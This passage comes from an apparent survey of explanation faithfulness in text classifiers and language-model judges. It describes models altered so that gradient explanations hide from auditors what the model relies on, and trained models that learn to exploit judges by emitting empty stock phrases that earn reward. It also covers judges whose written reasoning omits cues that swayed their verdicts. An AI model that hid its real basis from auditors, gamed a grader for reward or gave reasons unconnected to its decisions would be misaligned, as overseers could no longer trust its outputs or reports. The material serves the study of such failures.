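|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 29 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender bias | 11 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

When LIME was rerun on unedited film reviews, 17% of its top words changed. With XAIFooler's edits, 27% changed, so more than half of the change a user would see after the attack would have happened without it. On the two sets of longer texts, random edits added little to LIME's own variation. On the shortest texts, they changed the explanations almost as much as the edits XAIFooler searched for, probably because three replacements are more than a quarter of an 11-token text.

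Burger and colleagues give stronger evidence than the earlier studies that an explanation can change for no good reason. LIME produces different explanations for the same text and model, even though the computation behind the prediction is unchanged. Using more altered copies of the text reduces this variation but requires running the classifier more often.

### Models altered to hide what they use

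A model's developer may want to mislead an auditor about it. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) tested whether gradient explanations can be manipulated to do this. They combined a BERT classifier with a small second network that gives almost the same output for every label. The second network therefore barely affects the predictions, but its output has large gradients with respect to words the researchers chose.

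A function can have a steep slope even if its value barely changes. For example, $g(x) = \epsilon\sin(x/\epsilon^2)$ stays between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, but its slope reaches $1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, adding $g$ to a classifier $f$ changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 100. The gradient becomes $\nabla f + \nabla g$, and the second term can be much larger than the first.

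The researchers made the first word of the text look important. The table gives the percentage of texts in which that word ranked as the most important, before and after the change.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| SNLI | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| SQuAD | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
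| Surgeon or physician | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

The altered models gave the same label as the originals on 99% of the film reviews and 98% of the SNLI examples. In the last task, the classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from its training data, so that it relied heavily on gender. An auditor who looked for gendered words in the altered model's gradient explanations would mostly have seen the first word of the biography instead.

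Integrated gradients mostly resisted the manipulation. Between the baseline $x'$ and the text $x$, increases and decreases in the second network's output largely cancel, and the scores it contributes sum to $g(x) - g(x')$, which is close to zero. Wang and colleagues weakened this protection by first retraining the original classifier to have small gradients. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the film reviews but only 5.6% of the SNLI examples.

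The altered gradients also misled input reduction, which left irrelevant words behind. The same doubt doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues' 2018 results, because deleting words one by one selected the same words as the gradient in their experiments.

Wang and colleagues built the combined model so that the original classifier still determines nearly all the predictions, so the changed explanation does not reflect a changed reason for the label. The gradient is correct as a slope, but it is useless as a guide to what the label depends on. Nothing in ordinary training favors producing such a second network, so the experiment matters mainly when a model's suppliers have something to hide. It also gives auditors a reason to compare gradients with a method that removes words.

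### Whether the model or the method is unstable

When an edit changes an explanation without changing the label, either the model has responded differently to the new text or the explanation method has reacted too strongly to a small difference. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to distinguish these causes in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. They added random noise to the word vectors, which affects both the model and the explanation, and compared this with adding noise only to the model's output probabilities. If the explanations also varied in the second case, the method would be at fault.

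Tang and colleagues tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on three kinds of network and four datasets. They added noise to either the word vectors or the output probabilities, and set the two types so that accuracy fell by similar amounts at each of several levels. As the noise in the word vectors grew, the word rankings agreed less and less with the original ones. Noise in the output probabilities made no visible difference at any level. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

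The second result may follow from how they added the noise. Their formula for the new probability of label $k$ is

$$\tilde{P}_k = \frac{P_k + \varepsilon_k}{\sum_i (P_i + \varepsilon_i)} = \frac{P_k + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

In the formula, the noise $\varepsilon$ depends on the label but not on which incomplete copy of the text the model is processing. If every copy gets the same noise, the formula multiplies every probability for the predicted label by one constant and adds another. The added constant cancels when a method compares copies with and without a word, and the multiplier rescales all the scores equally, so their ranking cannot change as long as the multiplier is positive.

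Adding separate noise to each copy would properly test whether the methods are stable. At the highest level, the noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for probabilities between 0 and 1, and independent noise of that size should have disturbed the rankings. It did not, which suggests that the copies shared their noise. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the methods' stability, and Burger and colleagues' measurements show that LIME, at least, is unstable.

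There is better evidence that the models contribute to the changes. The explanations of the 200 French news classifiers varied even though LRP adds no randomness. Carter and colleagues also found that a subset of words sufficient for one network's prediction about a beer was usually not sufficient for another's. Neither finding shows that all of the variation reflects what the models rely on, since a method can also exaggerate small differences between models.

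A direct check would be to swap the explanations of two training runs and repeat the deletion test. In the toy example, deleting "dull" lowers the confidence by 0.222 in the run that ranks it first and by 0.072 in the other. If real explanations are faithful, each should predict the effect of deletions better for its own model than for the other. If they do equally well after the swap, the differences between them are probably noise. Zafar and colleagues had the model pairs and deletion test needed for this check, but reported only how well each explanation did on its own model.

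## Language-model judges misled by meaningless answers

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled examples. A large language model can classify texts without such training, by following instructions in its prompt. People often use one as a *judge*, which reads a question, a reference answer known to be correct and another model's answer, and outputs whether the two answers match. Some widely used judges have accepted answers with no content, such as a blank, most of the time. A judge can also explain its verdict, but the explanation often leaves out something that changed the verdict.

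### From a verdict to a reward

If $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer and $o$ the answer under review, the judge computes

$$J(q, a^*, o) \in \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

A language model normally predicts the next token by using a softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. When the prompt asks for only YES or NO, the model acts as a classifier with those two words as its labels. A model used this way to judge answers can recognise that "0.5" matches a reference of "1/2", which a program that compares characters can't do.

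Developers also use the verdicts to train other models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to each question, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with higher rewards. A YES usually earns 1 and a NO earns 0. A judge can also use more than two labels. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o sorted answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and only those it labeled correct earned 1.

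Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in such rewards. A popular training method compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards for all the answers to the same question. If $\mu$ is the mean of those rewards and $s$ their standard deviation, the answer's score, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

If the judge accepts one answer out of four, that answer gets a score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The scores are the same whether the accepted answer solves the problem or is blank.

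Random mistakes by a judge do limited damage to training. If the judge accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward is still $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. In one test that Gupta and Joshi report, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so the difference was 0.50. Training on such verdicts would be slower but would still favor right answers. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. If a judge accepts one meaningless phrase 90% of the time, a model that can solve only half the problems gets more reward by writing the phrase than by trying to solve them.

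A judge's wrong rejections can also spread to a model trained on its verdicts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new such questions. When the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know", the model named 94% of the capitals correctly, so training had not erased this knowledge.

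### Accepting answers with no content

A failed training run revealed the problem with meaningless answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's answers consisted of one stock phrase that introduces a solution, with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90% of the answers as correct. The judge did not change during training, so it already had this weakness, unlike in selective rationalisation, where the generator and predictor can develop a meaningless signal together.

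Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten answers without content: a blank, single punctuation marks, and stock words and phrases that announce a solution. Because none of these answers had content, every YES was a false positive. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems), AIME (Olympiad-level problems), and two datasets of general questions, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. The last column of the table gives the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers with human annotations.

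| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer and dataset | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
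| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

According to the paper's text, GPT-4o's rate for punctuation alone is as high as 35%. But in the detailed results, the 35.9% rate is for a blank answer to the arithmetic questions, and the highest rate for a single punctuation mark is 24.4%.

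A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how often it accepts empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Larger judges are not always safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, whose verdicts barely agreed with people's. The rate was high at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, low at 7 to 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion.

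The experimenters chose these ten answers deliberately, so the averages do not represent meaningless text in general. Testing randomly chosen words as a baseline would show whether the stock phrases have a special effect or whether the judges accept almost anything that contains no definite wrong answer.

### Repaired judges and newer ones

The two repaired judges in the table learned from extra examples. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had graded. They then had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it NO. These first sentences usually say what the problem asks for without beginning to solve it. None of the ten test answers was among these first sentences.

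Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B and lowered the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 0.1%. The added sentences account for only a small part of this drop, because Multi-sub RM, an existing judge trained from the same model on the same 160,000 answers without them, already had a rate of 1.1%. The added sentences made more difference to the highest rate, which was 11.5% for Multi-sub RM and 2.9% for Master-RM-7B. Adding them did not noticeably harm ordinary grading. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders at 0.90 and Multi-sub RM at 0.91.

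Feng and colleagues' repair for input reduction worked only with fragments found by a search. For the judges, ordinary opening sentences were enough, and they also protected against answers that were just a punctuation mark. But nobody searched for new meaningless answers that would mislead the repaired judges, and Gupta and Joshi note that this repair has not been tested inside a training run.

They also describe a harder test by Li, Wu and Liu, who fine-tuned a judge on misleading tokens found by a search. Across ten training runs with different seeds, the fine-tuning cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses that false positives had caused. But when the researchers searched again, the fine-tuned judges accepted the newly found tokens 8.75% to 31% of the time.

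Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, give no rate for empty answers on any judge released that year, so it is unclear how current judges would do. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) were wrong answers they accepted, though this share also depends on how many of the answers they graded were wrong. GPT-5 did much better in *EvilGenie* (2025), with one false positive on the unambiguous problems, but its task was to detect programs that cheat on their tests, which is quite different from comparing an answer with a reference.

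### Asking the judge to reason first

The causes researchers suggested for the earlier classifiers' errors don't fully apply to these judges. Nobody had fine-tuned the general-purpose models for this grading task, so their errors are less likely to come from the quirks of one labelled dataset. These models may instead have a default answer, like the fact-checking classifiers that perhaps label a claim "refuted" when nothing in it matches the evidence.

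Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may also be misled because it solves the question itself and compares the reference with its own solution instead of the answer under review. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0 on AIME.

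On NaturalReasoning, though, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the judge often accepted an empty answer even without a question to solve. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the empty answers to Olympiad-level problems, which is also hard to explain by the model solving the problems, because such a small model is unlikely to have solved that many.

Unlike the earlier classifiers, a judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues asked four judges to compare the answers step by step, sampled five replies and took the majority verdict. These are the average false-positive rates without and with this procedure. The AIME averages for the two Llama models come from their rates for individual answers.

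| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

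The rate fell in 12 of the 20 cases and rose in the other 8, including all 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject. Because they introduced reasoning and voting together, their results don't show the effect of reasoning alone.

On mathematics problems, however, every judge with reasoning accepted empty answers most often at grade-school level, less often at high-school level and least often at Olympiad level. Without reasoning, only Qwen2.5-72B showed this order. One would expect this pattern if a judge that reasons solves the problem itself, finds that its solution agrees with the reference and outputs YES. Pairing an empty answer with a wrong reference would test this explanation, because a judge that solves the problem correctly should then output NO.

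Later studies also find that reasoning helps only sometimes. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), it improves verdicts on mathematics and code, makes little difference to factual recall, and can do harm by introducing irrelevant considerations. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested was worse at recognising malicious prompts with its reasoning mode on, though the experimenters allowed only a little reasoning.

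*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with judges that reason still produced better models than training with judges that don't. But after enough training, Llama-3.1-8B learned to mislead stronger judges such as GPT-4.1.

### Written reasons that omit an irrelevant cue

A judge's written reasoning also serves as an explanation of its verdict. Unlike attribution scores, this reasoning is text that the model generates like any other, so it can give a convincing reason that has nothing to do with the verdict. To test for this, researchers add an irrelevant cue to the prompt and check whether the verdict changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. As with a planted feature, they know what caused the change, but they don't have to retrain the model.

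Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judges to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, they added made-up labels, such as that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text with the favored label and with the other one. These are the results for stories:

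| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The labels changed at least 35% of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts, yet none of its reasons mentioned the date. This minimum follows from the 71-point shift, because if swapping the labels reverses a choice, they must have changed at least one of the two verdicts. Many verdicts would have been the same without the labels, so not every reason would be expected to mention them.

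The judges' reasons mentioned the date more often on factual questions, in 57% of cases for Qwen3-235B and 46% for Gemma 3, with shifts of 32 and 37 points respectively. The date is arguably relevant there, since a factual answer from 1950 may be outdated. The prompt also listed the chosen text before the reason, so a judge that followed this order gave its verdict before writing its explanation.

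*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. Depending on the version, the sentence said that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. Labels changed most when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before its verdict, judged subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% with the one about release. A keyword search found no mention of these consequences in any of the 4,560 pieces of reasoning it wrote after reading such a sentence.

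That total makes the omission look larger than it is. The change from 33.1% to 23.3% is about 15 of 150 responses, and the stated consequences may not have influenced most of the other verdicts, in which case there was nothing to mention. The experiment also had no control with an unrelated extra sentence, so it can't show whether the stated consequences mattered or whether any added sentence would have changed some verdicts. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons moved towards leniency, but they count comparisons with no change as lenient.

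*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that omits a cue may still report how the model reached its answer. Suppose a hint that the answer is B leads a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments lead it to choose B. Its reasoning doesn't fully explain why it considered B, but the arguments did produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to distinguish such cases. Complete reasoning should contain everything in the prompt that affects the answer, so once we know the reasoning, also knowing the prompt should barely help us predict the answer. Reasoning doesn't meet this standard when a hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning almost the same.

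Deciding whether reasoning relies on a hint is also difficult. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts a mention of the hint only if the model used it as a reason for its answer, so mentioning the hint just to dismiss it doesn't count. Three language-model judges make this decision, and their errors can affect the result.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tries to prevent irrelevant labels from influencing language models that judge summaries. The judge first writes notes on each summary, quoting the source text. It can't change these notes afterwards and must base its scores on them. The paper reports that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels than judging without fixed notes. The labels could still affect which evidence goes into the notes, so a reader would have to check whether the notes left out anything important.

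Written reasons also have an advantage over word scores because they can refer to something missing. A judge can write that an answer contains no solution, whereas word scores could not show that a label depended on the absence of "John". The reasoning can be right even when the verdict is wrong. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten judges assessed the same evidence for 293 claims. Eight of them sometimes gave reasoning that contradicted their verdict, and in 19 of these 27 cases the reasoning supported the correct label.

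## Whether a fragile classifier makes its explanations untrustworthy

It is tempting to infer from these experiments that nobody should trust the explanations of a fragile classifier. In steps, the argument goes:

1. The classifier's label responds to words that are irrelevant to the task, or stays the same when the relevant words are gone.
2. An explanation presents the label as resting on reasons.
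3. The classifier had no such reasons, so the explanation misleads its readers.

There is good evidence that irrelevant words can fool text classifiers, although a word that looks meaningless to people can still correlate with the label across a dataset. The claim that this makes their explanations untrustworthy is weaker. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP estimate how much each word influences the output, not whether that influence is justified, so readers are adding their own assumption when they treat a highlighted word as a good reason.

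### Faithful explanations of bad models

Feng and colleagues blame the model, not leave-one-out, for a missing highlight in their football question. Leave-one-out would not highlight "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team, because the model gives the word little importance. A reader who noticed the missing highlight would learn that the model was making little use of the team's name.

They also note that a model sometimes starts to neglect an essential word only after a few unimportant words have been removed. Leave-one-out on the full text would then highlight the essential word without revealing the problem.

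An explanation can also highlight sensible words that the model did not use. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the program made the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge's mistake has legal consequences, and nothing in the explanation would make the judge suspicious.

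A fragile classifier can have faithful explanations, so the argument fails as it stands. A narrower version still holds, because many explanation methods run the classifier on texts with words missing, and a classifier that responds arbitrarily to such texts will produce arbitrary scores. Zafar and colleagues list this among the possible causes of the unstable attributions they found. They add that Feng and colleagues' 2018 results don't carry over directly, because Feng and colleagues deleted the least important words first, while their own deletion test starts with the most important. The problem also doesn't make every explanation unreliable. LIME relies on incomplete texts, yet it almost always found the single token that Bastings and colleagues had planted in BERT's training data.

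### What tests of faithfulness assume

Showing that an explanation is unfaithful requires a definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition, but they identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers use. They describe these assumptions without defending them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Zafar and colleagues relied on it when they blamed the explanation methods for giving different explanations for two training runs. One could equally conclude that the assumption is false and the two trained models used different reasoning processes.

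The *prediction assumption* applies the same idea to one model and two similar texts: the model reaches similar decisions on them if and only if its reasoning is similar. Programs such as TextExplanationFooler depend on this assumption when they search for edits that change the explanation but not the label. The 2018 example, in which removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least, also conflicts with either this assumption or the explanation.

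The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Any explanation that gives each word one score needs something like this assumption. Feng and colleagues similarly write that a heatmap suggests a weighted combination of words, as in a linear model, and can mislead if the model combines words differently. The planted shortcut in which the order of two tokens decides the label breaks the assumption, since neither token has a contribution of its own.

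In each case, a bad result counts against the explanation method only if the assumption holds. Jacovi and Goldberg also see little point in collecting more counterexamples. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the purpose. They suggest that a method might be faithful for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. The experiments so far fit this suggestion reasonably well, since the fragments were sensible for beer and film reviews but nonsensical for SQuAD.

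### Two words that do the same work

The linearity assumption also fails when words are redundant, which is common in reviews because people repeat their praise. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and a classifier gives "positive" a confidence of 0.95 if at least one of them is present and 0.50 if neither is.

Leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0, because the other word keeps the confidence at 0.95. Yet removing both lowers it by 0.45. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the words could arrive. The word that arrives first adds 0.45 and the other adds nothing, so each gets

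$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.95) = 0.225$$

SHAP's scores add up to the right total, but they don't show that the two words are redundant. If a different classifier needed both words to reach 0.95 and stayed at 0.50 with only one, whichever word was added second would add the 0.45, and the SHAP scores would be the same. The last column of this table uses the method of Carter and colleagues, which collects small sets of words, each set being enough to reach a chosen confidence, here 0.9.

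| Classifier | Leave-one-out, each word | SHAP, each word | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0.225 | "superb"; "brilliant" |
| Both words are needed | 0.45 | 0.225 | "superb" with "brilliant" |

Only leave-one-out and the sufficient sets distinguish the classifiers, and only SHAP's scores add up to the full change in confidence. These methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that attribution fails when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. For the redundant classifier, leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing one word alone, but a reader who concludes that the word doesn't matter is misusing the method in this way.

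Redundancy also affects the standard tests. With the redundant classifier, the one-word rationale "superb" has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible score here, because the word alone keeps the confidence at 0.95. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score, because deleting the word doesn't change the confidence. "Brilliant" gets the same two scores. An explanation that shows "superb" and one that shows "brilliant" both correctly name a word that is enough for the label, but a measure of overlap would count them as completely different. Zafar and colleagues mention this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of their results.

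Redundancy can even produce a counterexample to the model assumption. Two simple programs could implement the redundant classifier, one checking for "superb" first and for "brilliant" only if "superb" is missing, and the other checking in the opposite order. They give the same output for every text, but on a review containing both words, one uses only "superb" and the other only "brilliant". The implementation invariance of Sundararajan and colleagues requires identical explanations for both programs, but an account of the steps each one took would have to differ. No method that relies only on a model's outputs can produce that account, because the outputs are identical.

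Some explanations are unstable because of estimation error, not redundancy. SHAP's definition fixes the score at 0.225, so a program that estimated 0.10 one day and 0.35 the next for the same model and text would be wrong both times. LIME's variation between repeated runs is also estimation error.

### Logic traps in testing attributions

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual tests of attributions all rest on mistakes in reasoning.

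Judging an attribution by whether people agree with it is a mistake, because a model may not process text as people do. One study, for example, preferred a method because it alone scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite". Ju and colleagues showed how differently a model can behave by training BERT on RACE, a collection of reading tests in which each question comes with a passage and several possible answers. The model answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers left every question blank, it gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful explanation of such answers would give the question little weight, but human annotators would mark that explanation as wrong.

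The researchers say that this is obviously different from how people answer, but they did not test people. In their example, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". A person could tell from these that the question is about somebody's attitude, and might do fairly well without seeing it too.

Ju and colleagues accept that an attribution method's agreement with people is some evidence for the method. Most attribution methods have no access to human annotations, so any sensible words they highlight probably came from the model. Disagreement doesn't prove the method wrong, because the model may be at fault. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since gradient scores highlighted many of the same tokens after Zafar and colleagues reset the classifier's top layers to random values.

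Deletion tests can also mislead. They delete the top-ranked word and record the fall in confidence, which is exactly what the attribution method *leave-one-out* does. Ju and colleagues therefore say that such a test compares one attribution method with another and doesn't measure faithfulness. To show this, they explained a BERT classifier's predictions on SST-2 with leave-one-out and two other methods. *Marg* averages over likely replacements for a word instead of deleting it. *HEDGE* scores a span of text by how far the prediction stays from the decision boundary when padding tokens replace all the other words. They then scored the explanations with different versions of AOPC. Higher is better in every column.

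| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced with likely words | Unimportant words replaced with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that they can make any of the three methods look best, and that nobody should use such tests to compare methods.

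Their table doesn't fully support that claim. HEDGE comes last in every test that alters the important words, whether by deletion or replacement. It wins only when the test alters the unimportant words instead, which is closer to measuring sufficiency than comprehensiveness. With replacement, Marg beats leave-one-out by only 0.013. The results are good evidence against relying on small differences in one test, but they don't show that deletion tests are uninformative. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, which would show how much all three methods have in common.

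There are two partial replies to the charge of circularity. Hase and colleagues argue that removing the words really did cause the fall in the model's output. A test that measures this effect answers a clear question, even if it doesn't fully explain the model's reasoning. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh address the dependence on how one alters the text. They report that their results were very consistent across the language models that rewrote the texts, and less consistent with simpler ways of replacing tokens. But those models all do the same kind of editing, so their agreement can't show that it is the right kind.

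When an explanation changes and the label does not, the model's reasoning may have changed, so the attribution method is not necessarily at fault. Ju and colleagues point out that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two labels a model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time. To test whether the model itself changes, they used a design like selective rationalisation, in which an extractor selects words and a classifier receives only those. They then searched for near-synonym replacements that would change the selection but not the label, treating a word and its synonym as the same when comparing selections. With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences had an edited version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection. With up to 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

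In those cases, the classifier clearly received different information, but the whole model may not have reasoned differently. The extractor processes the full text, so it could determine the label first and then select words to convey it, as Zheng and colleagues warn. In a review with both "superb" and "brilliant", it could also switch from one to the other for a trivial reason. The search also looked for the worst case, and Ju and colleagues don't say how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect. Their experiment does show that the label can stay the same while the model's internal processing changes greatly, which makes unstable explanations weaker evidence against attributions.

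They suggest testing attributions on models that withstand attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions, so that the model's reasoning is more likely to stay the same. The results of Sinha and colleagues make both measures look unpromising, since explanations changed a great deal even for a model trained against attacks and for one that stayed confident.

### Showing people randomly chosen words

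Unfaithful explanation methods would do less harm if readers could tell false explanations from faithful ones. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested how people respond to highlights unrelated to the prediction.

The participants played a social media manager who has to find offensive tweets. They labelled 15 tweets themselves, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's label next to each. The labels came from one of three classifiers. The first was a convolutional network with 97% accuracy, and the second was a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately weakened, with 76% accuracy. The third was the same kind of network as the first but trained on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time. Each participant saw either four highlighted words that the researchers had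 selected to reflect the classifier, four random highlighted words, or no highlights. Combining the three classifiers with the three highlighting conditions gave nine groups, with 286 valid participants in total.

The researchers checked the highlights by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. The labels matched those for the full tweets at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The random highlights were somewhat informative because the tweets averaged only 14 to 15 words, so a random draw of four often included an important one.

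Participants used a five-point scale to rate their trust in the system and how well they understood it. These average scores come from Papenmeier's thesis, which the paper is based on and which gives more detailed results.

| Classifier's accuracy | Trust: faithful words | Random words | No words | Understanding: faithful words | Random words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.73 | 4.15 |
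| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 3.82 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.94 |

The classifier's accuracy affected people's trust the most. Highlighting words never raised trust, and for the most accurate classifier even faithful highlights lowered it. Highlighting random words lowered trust further only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, perhaps because its mistakes made people look more closely.

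The researchers describe no measure of whether participants noticed that the words were random, so we can only guess from the scores. With the 76% classifier, random words lowered both trust and understanding, so people must have responded to something odd about them. With the 97% classifier, people trusted the system equally whether the words were faithful or random. They may not have noticed the difference, or the faithful words may have looked strange as well.

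Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. But their participants could easily tell that the classifier was bad, because they had already labelled the same tweets and it got almost every one wrong. People who use a classifier because they can't judge the texts themselves wouldn't be able to spot its errors this way.

The researchers also recorded how often participants switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one. With the most accurate classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases with faithful words, 17% with random words and 6% with none. If these figures held up, they would mean that faithful highlights made people more willing to accept mistakes. But according to the thesis, they rest on very few people. With faithful words, 16 of the 30 participants never saw the classifier make a mistake, and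 only four of the other 14 (29%) switched to a wrong label.

### Newer studies of readers

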